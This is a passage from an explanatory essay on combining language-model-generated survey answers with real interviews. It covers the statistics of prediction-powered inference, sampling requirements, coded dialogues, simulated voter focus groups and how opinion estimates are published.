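With λ = 0, the researcher ignores the model and reports 71%. With λ = 1, the estimate is 73%, as before, and with λ = 0.2 it is 71.4%.

To find the best weight, let ρ be the correlation between real and generated answers across people, and let σ_Y and σ_f be the standard deviations of the two sets of answers. If the supply of generated answers is unlimited,

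variance of the estimate = (σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_f + λ²σ_f²) / n

This variance is smallest when λ = ρσ_Y / σ_f, where it equals σ_Y²(1 − ρ²) / n. With that weight, n interviews combined with generated answers give as precise an estimate as n / (1 − ρ²) interviews alone. The table shows this equivalent number for 1,000 interviews. Its last column assumes that generated answers vary as much as real ones.

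| Correlation | Value with the best weight | Value with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1,042 | 625 |
| 0.35 | 1,140 | 769 |
| 0.50 | 1,333 | 1,000 |
| 0.80 | 2,778 | 2,500 |

With a correlation of 0.20, about what Peng's digital twins achieved, an unlimited number of generated answers adds the equivalent of 42 interviews. On an evenly divided question, the margin of error shrinks from 3.10 points to 3.04. With a correlation of 0.80, it would shrink to 1.86 points.

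The last column shows why unweighted correction can do worse than interviews alone. With a weight of 1, the researcher must estimate the average of f − Y from the interviews. If the predictions are poor, this difference varies more from person to person than the answers do, so the correction adds more noise than the generated answers remove. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that when interviews are a small share of the data, there is a gain only if the variance of f is less than twice its covariance with Y. At a correlation of 0.20, the standard deviation of the generated answers would have to be less than 40% of the real answers' standard deviation.

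Choosing the best weight prevents this loss in large samples, but a researcher with few interviews may choose a poor weight. Song and colleagues report that, for normally distributed data, the weighted method beats interviews alone only if the correlation exceeds 1 / √(n − 2), where n is the number of interviews. This threshold is 0.20 with 27 interviews and about 0.03 with 1,000.

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, adapted the method for social science. They treat human answers as the gold standard and generated answers as observations that may or may not be informative, and they show how to choose the best mix for a given budget. In their study of moral dilemmas, 10,000 human decisions combined with 100,000 generated ones were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions, which implies a correlation of about 0.35 between generated and human decisions.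 Hullman and colleagues describe another test, on two large social surveys, in which the gain was at most 14%.

Even a small gain may be worthwhile if it is cheap enough. A typical survey response might cost several dollars, according to van Loon and Kanopka (2026) in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*. If a response costs $5 and a generated answer costs one cent, adding 10,000 generated answers to 1,000 interviews would cost $100. At a correlation of 0.20 between generated and human answers, they would replace about 38 interviews, worth $190, which hardly justifies the extra work. At 0.80, they would replace about 1,390, worth nearly $7,000.

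Better models may raise the correlation, but Hullman and colleagues expect limits, because people answer the same question differently on different days and their views on one issue often reveal little about their views on another. They also ask whether a researcher with enough interviews to measure the model's error would do just as well with the interviews alone. In most opinion surveys, they probably would. The method is more useful where interviews are expensive and a little extra precision matters, as in a trial of a health programme.

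### Who has to be interviewed

The correction applies the error found among the people interviewed to everyone else, so those people have to be a random sample of the population that the generated answers represent. If some people were more likely to be selected than others, reweighting can fix this as long as the researcher knows the selection probabilities. Suppose a model overstates support for euthanasia by 20 points among weekly churchgoers, who make up a quarter of the public, and by 4 points among everyone else, for an average error of 8 points. If half of the people interviewed are churchgoers and the researcher doesn't reweight, the measured error will be 12 points and the corrected estimate will be 4 points too low.

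Generated answers can't repair a poor sample. Song and colleagues tested cases in which people's opinions affected whether their answers were missing, as when opponents of euthanasia refuse to be interviewed. Every method gave biased results, including using interviews alone.

The profiles must also come from the population being studied. Li, Chen and colleagues found that simulated votes moved left as a model wrote more of each persona. If a model invented the 100,000 profiles and the 1,000 belonged to real people, the correction would leave that shift in the estimate. Taking all the profiles from a representative survey, as Argyle and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

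The model must not be trained on the same interviews that the researcher uses to correct it. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 people's answers will make unusually small errors on those people, so using their answers for the correction will make the confidence interval too narrow. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the interviews into several parts and using each part to correct a model trained on the others.

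Correcting the estimate for the whole public does not make the estimates for each group accurate. A pollster who wants to know what Black Republicans think still has to interview them. The survey that Shor and colleagues used had 121 Black Republicans. If generated answers had a correlation of 0.20 with theirs, adding the generated answers would make the estimate about as precise as interviewing 126. This is a serious problem for companies that recommend generated respondents for hard-to-reach groups.

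The survey respondents must also be human. Anyone can join an opt-in online survey, and Kennedy calculates that five bots each answering 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey could earn $30,000 a month. If bots answer the survey meant for humans, its answers will look more like the model's. The correlation will rise, the correction will shrink, and the model will seem more accurate than it is. Pew Research Center avoids this by picking home addresses at random and inviting people by post. It also limits the number of surveys, so someone who used AI to answer them would earn about $22 a month at its rates of pay.

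### Dialogues coded for stance or argument

A language model can misread what people said or write things that people would not say. Prediction-powered inference deals well with misreading. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 real comments on euthanasia, and a model labels 30% of them as mentioning a doctor's duty to preserve life. People then label a random 500 of them and find the argument in 24%, while the model finds it in 32% of the same 500. With a weight of 1, the corrected share is 30 − (32 − 24), or 22%.

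*Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) uses the method in this way for messages that a model has sorted into categories. Hullman and colleagues expect larger gains from such labelling than from predicting opinions, because the text contains most of what the labeller needs. The gains may be smaller for stance than for other labels, since Goyal's raters often disagreed about it. When human labels are that uncertain, the correction requires averaging several people's labels.

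Applying the same procedure to generated dialogues gives an accurate count of what generated speakers said. To learn about people, the researcher has to pair human discussions with simulations of the same discussions, as DEBATE did. Y could then record whether anyone in a human group changed sides, and f could record whether anyone changed sides in the simulated version. The researcher would simulate thousands more groups from the profiles of people who had never met, and use the human groups to correct the result. The sample size is the number of groups, because members of a group influence one another. DEBATE would therefore count as 697 observations, although 2,788 people took part.

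Dialogues with assigned stances still can't help estimate how many people hold each view. Because f is the same every time, its two averages cancel out and the formula returns the interview result.

The method also requires the researcher to choose the categories beforehand. If the model doesn't generate an argument and the researcher doesn't think of it, nobody will count it, even if many real opponents make it.

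### Drafting, searching and rehearsing

Generated opinions need less human data alongside them when nobody will report them as facts about the public. A pollster drafting a question on euthanasia can have a model answer it as various personas and see whether some of the answers are about assisted suicide instead. The pollster should then ask a few real people to explain in their own words what the question means.

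Using a model to predict which of many wordings will change people's answers is riskier. Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison with 156 published studies in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human study had found none. Suppose 10 of 100 wordings make a difference. At those rates, the model would flag about 8 of the 10 and 75 of the other 90, so a flagged wording would be no more likely to matter than one picked at random. This is a pessimistic case, because the two figures are maximums and some of the human studies may have missed real effects. Ranking wordings by the size of the predicted effect may work better, but the pollster still has to test the top-ranked ones on people in a randomised experiment.

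Kim and colleagues' prompt for variety is a reasonable way to start finding arguments. Researchers can then ask an open question to people who have not seen the resulting list, to find out what it lacks. If 5% of people would mention an argument, asking 60 people at random gives about a 95% chance of hearing it at least once. Finding out how common each argument is would require a larger representative sample.

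A moderator can rehearse a discussion with simulated participants, including one who talks too much, and try out rules such as equal speaking time. This is useful practice, but it doesn't show how a real discussion will end, since simulated groups agree too readily. Before relying on a format, the moderator should run it with at least one live group and have members write down their views privately before and after. Rehearsal works as training if people who rehearsed with a model do better against real opponents than people who did not.

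### Simulated voter focus groups

Political parties use focus groups both to see how voters form and justify their views together and to choose between messages. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) argue that the first purpose requires a live group, however little is at stake. They accept simulations for comparing messages, under conditions that become stricter as the consequences of a mistake become more serious.

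| What the party will do with the result | What the simulation needs |
|---|---|
| Learn from it internally | Prompted personas, with or without data on real voters |
| Make a limited choice that it can reverse | Personas built from voter data, with corrections from real people |
| Buy advertising or target voters | Corrections from real people, and live groups or experiments before anything goes out |

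The ban on simulating how voters form views relies partly on old evidence, including Taubenfeld's GPT-3.5 debates, but newer evidence also supports it. Jang and colleagues found that when agents on recent models changed sides, most of the changes did not depend on hearing the other agents. A party would run such a simulation to see how hearing other people affects voters' views.

Novelli and colleagues give the example of a party with three messages for swing voters. In the simulation, message A does best but raises doubts about credibility, B comes second, and C attracts little interest. The party then holds three live sessions with swing voters, a stricter check than the rules require for that kind of choice. If the party drops C because of the simulation alone, it will never learn whether real voters would have liked that message. The live sessions should therefore include some messages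 that did badly in the simulation.

In *Marginal Moments*, the polling company Ipsos ran AI personas through a British general election campaign. After reading statements from local candidates, four out of five personas preferred a candidate from a party they had not previously favoured. Real voters might be as easy to win over, but it is at least as likely that the personas responded too strongly to the statements. A party could test this by showing the same statements to a random half of a group of real voters and comparing the two halves' preferences. Ipsos says its personas cannot fully replicate human decision making and are most useful for early creative work.

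Novelli and colleagues warn that a faction within a party could keep commissioning simulations until one gives the result the faction wants. Simulations are cheap enough to make this easy, so a party should agree on the prompts and the number of runs in advance. The researchers also worry that if parties stop talking to voters, they will lose the skill of interpreting what voters say.

### Publishing opinion estimates

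Anyone who publishes an estimate of public opinion needs to put that question to a random sample of the public. They should report the estimate from the interviews alone next to the corrected one, with the number of interviews and the weight given to the model. In the earlier example, readers would see 71% from the interviews and 71.4% after correction with a weight of 0.2, and could judge how much the model had contributed. Pew Research Center experiments with generated respondents for its own learning but does not report their answers as public opinion.

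A false estimate can also affect the opinions it is meant to describe. In Karpas's *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, worries that leaders will ask AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public as fact. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* similarly warns that such research could blur the difference between measuring opinion and manufacturing it. Published figures may also end up in the text used to train later models. If those models repeat a wrong figure, the repetition could look like confirmation, and exposing the mistake would require new interviews.
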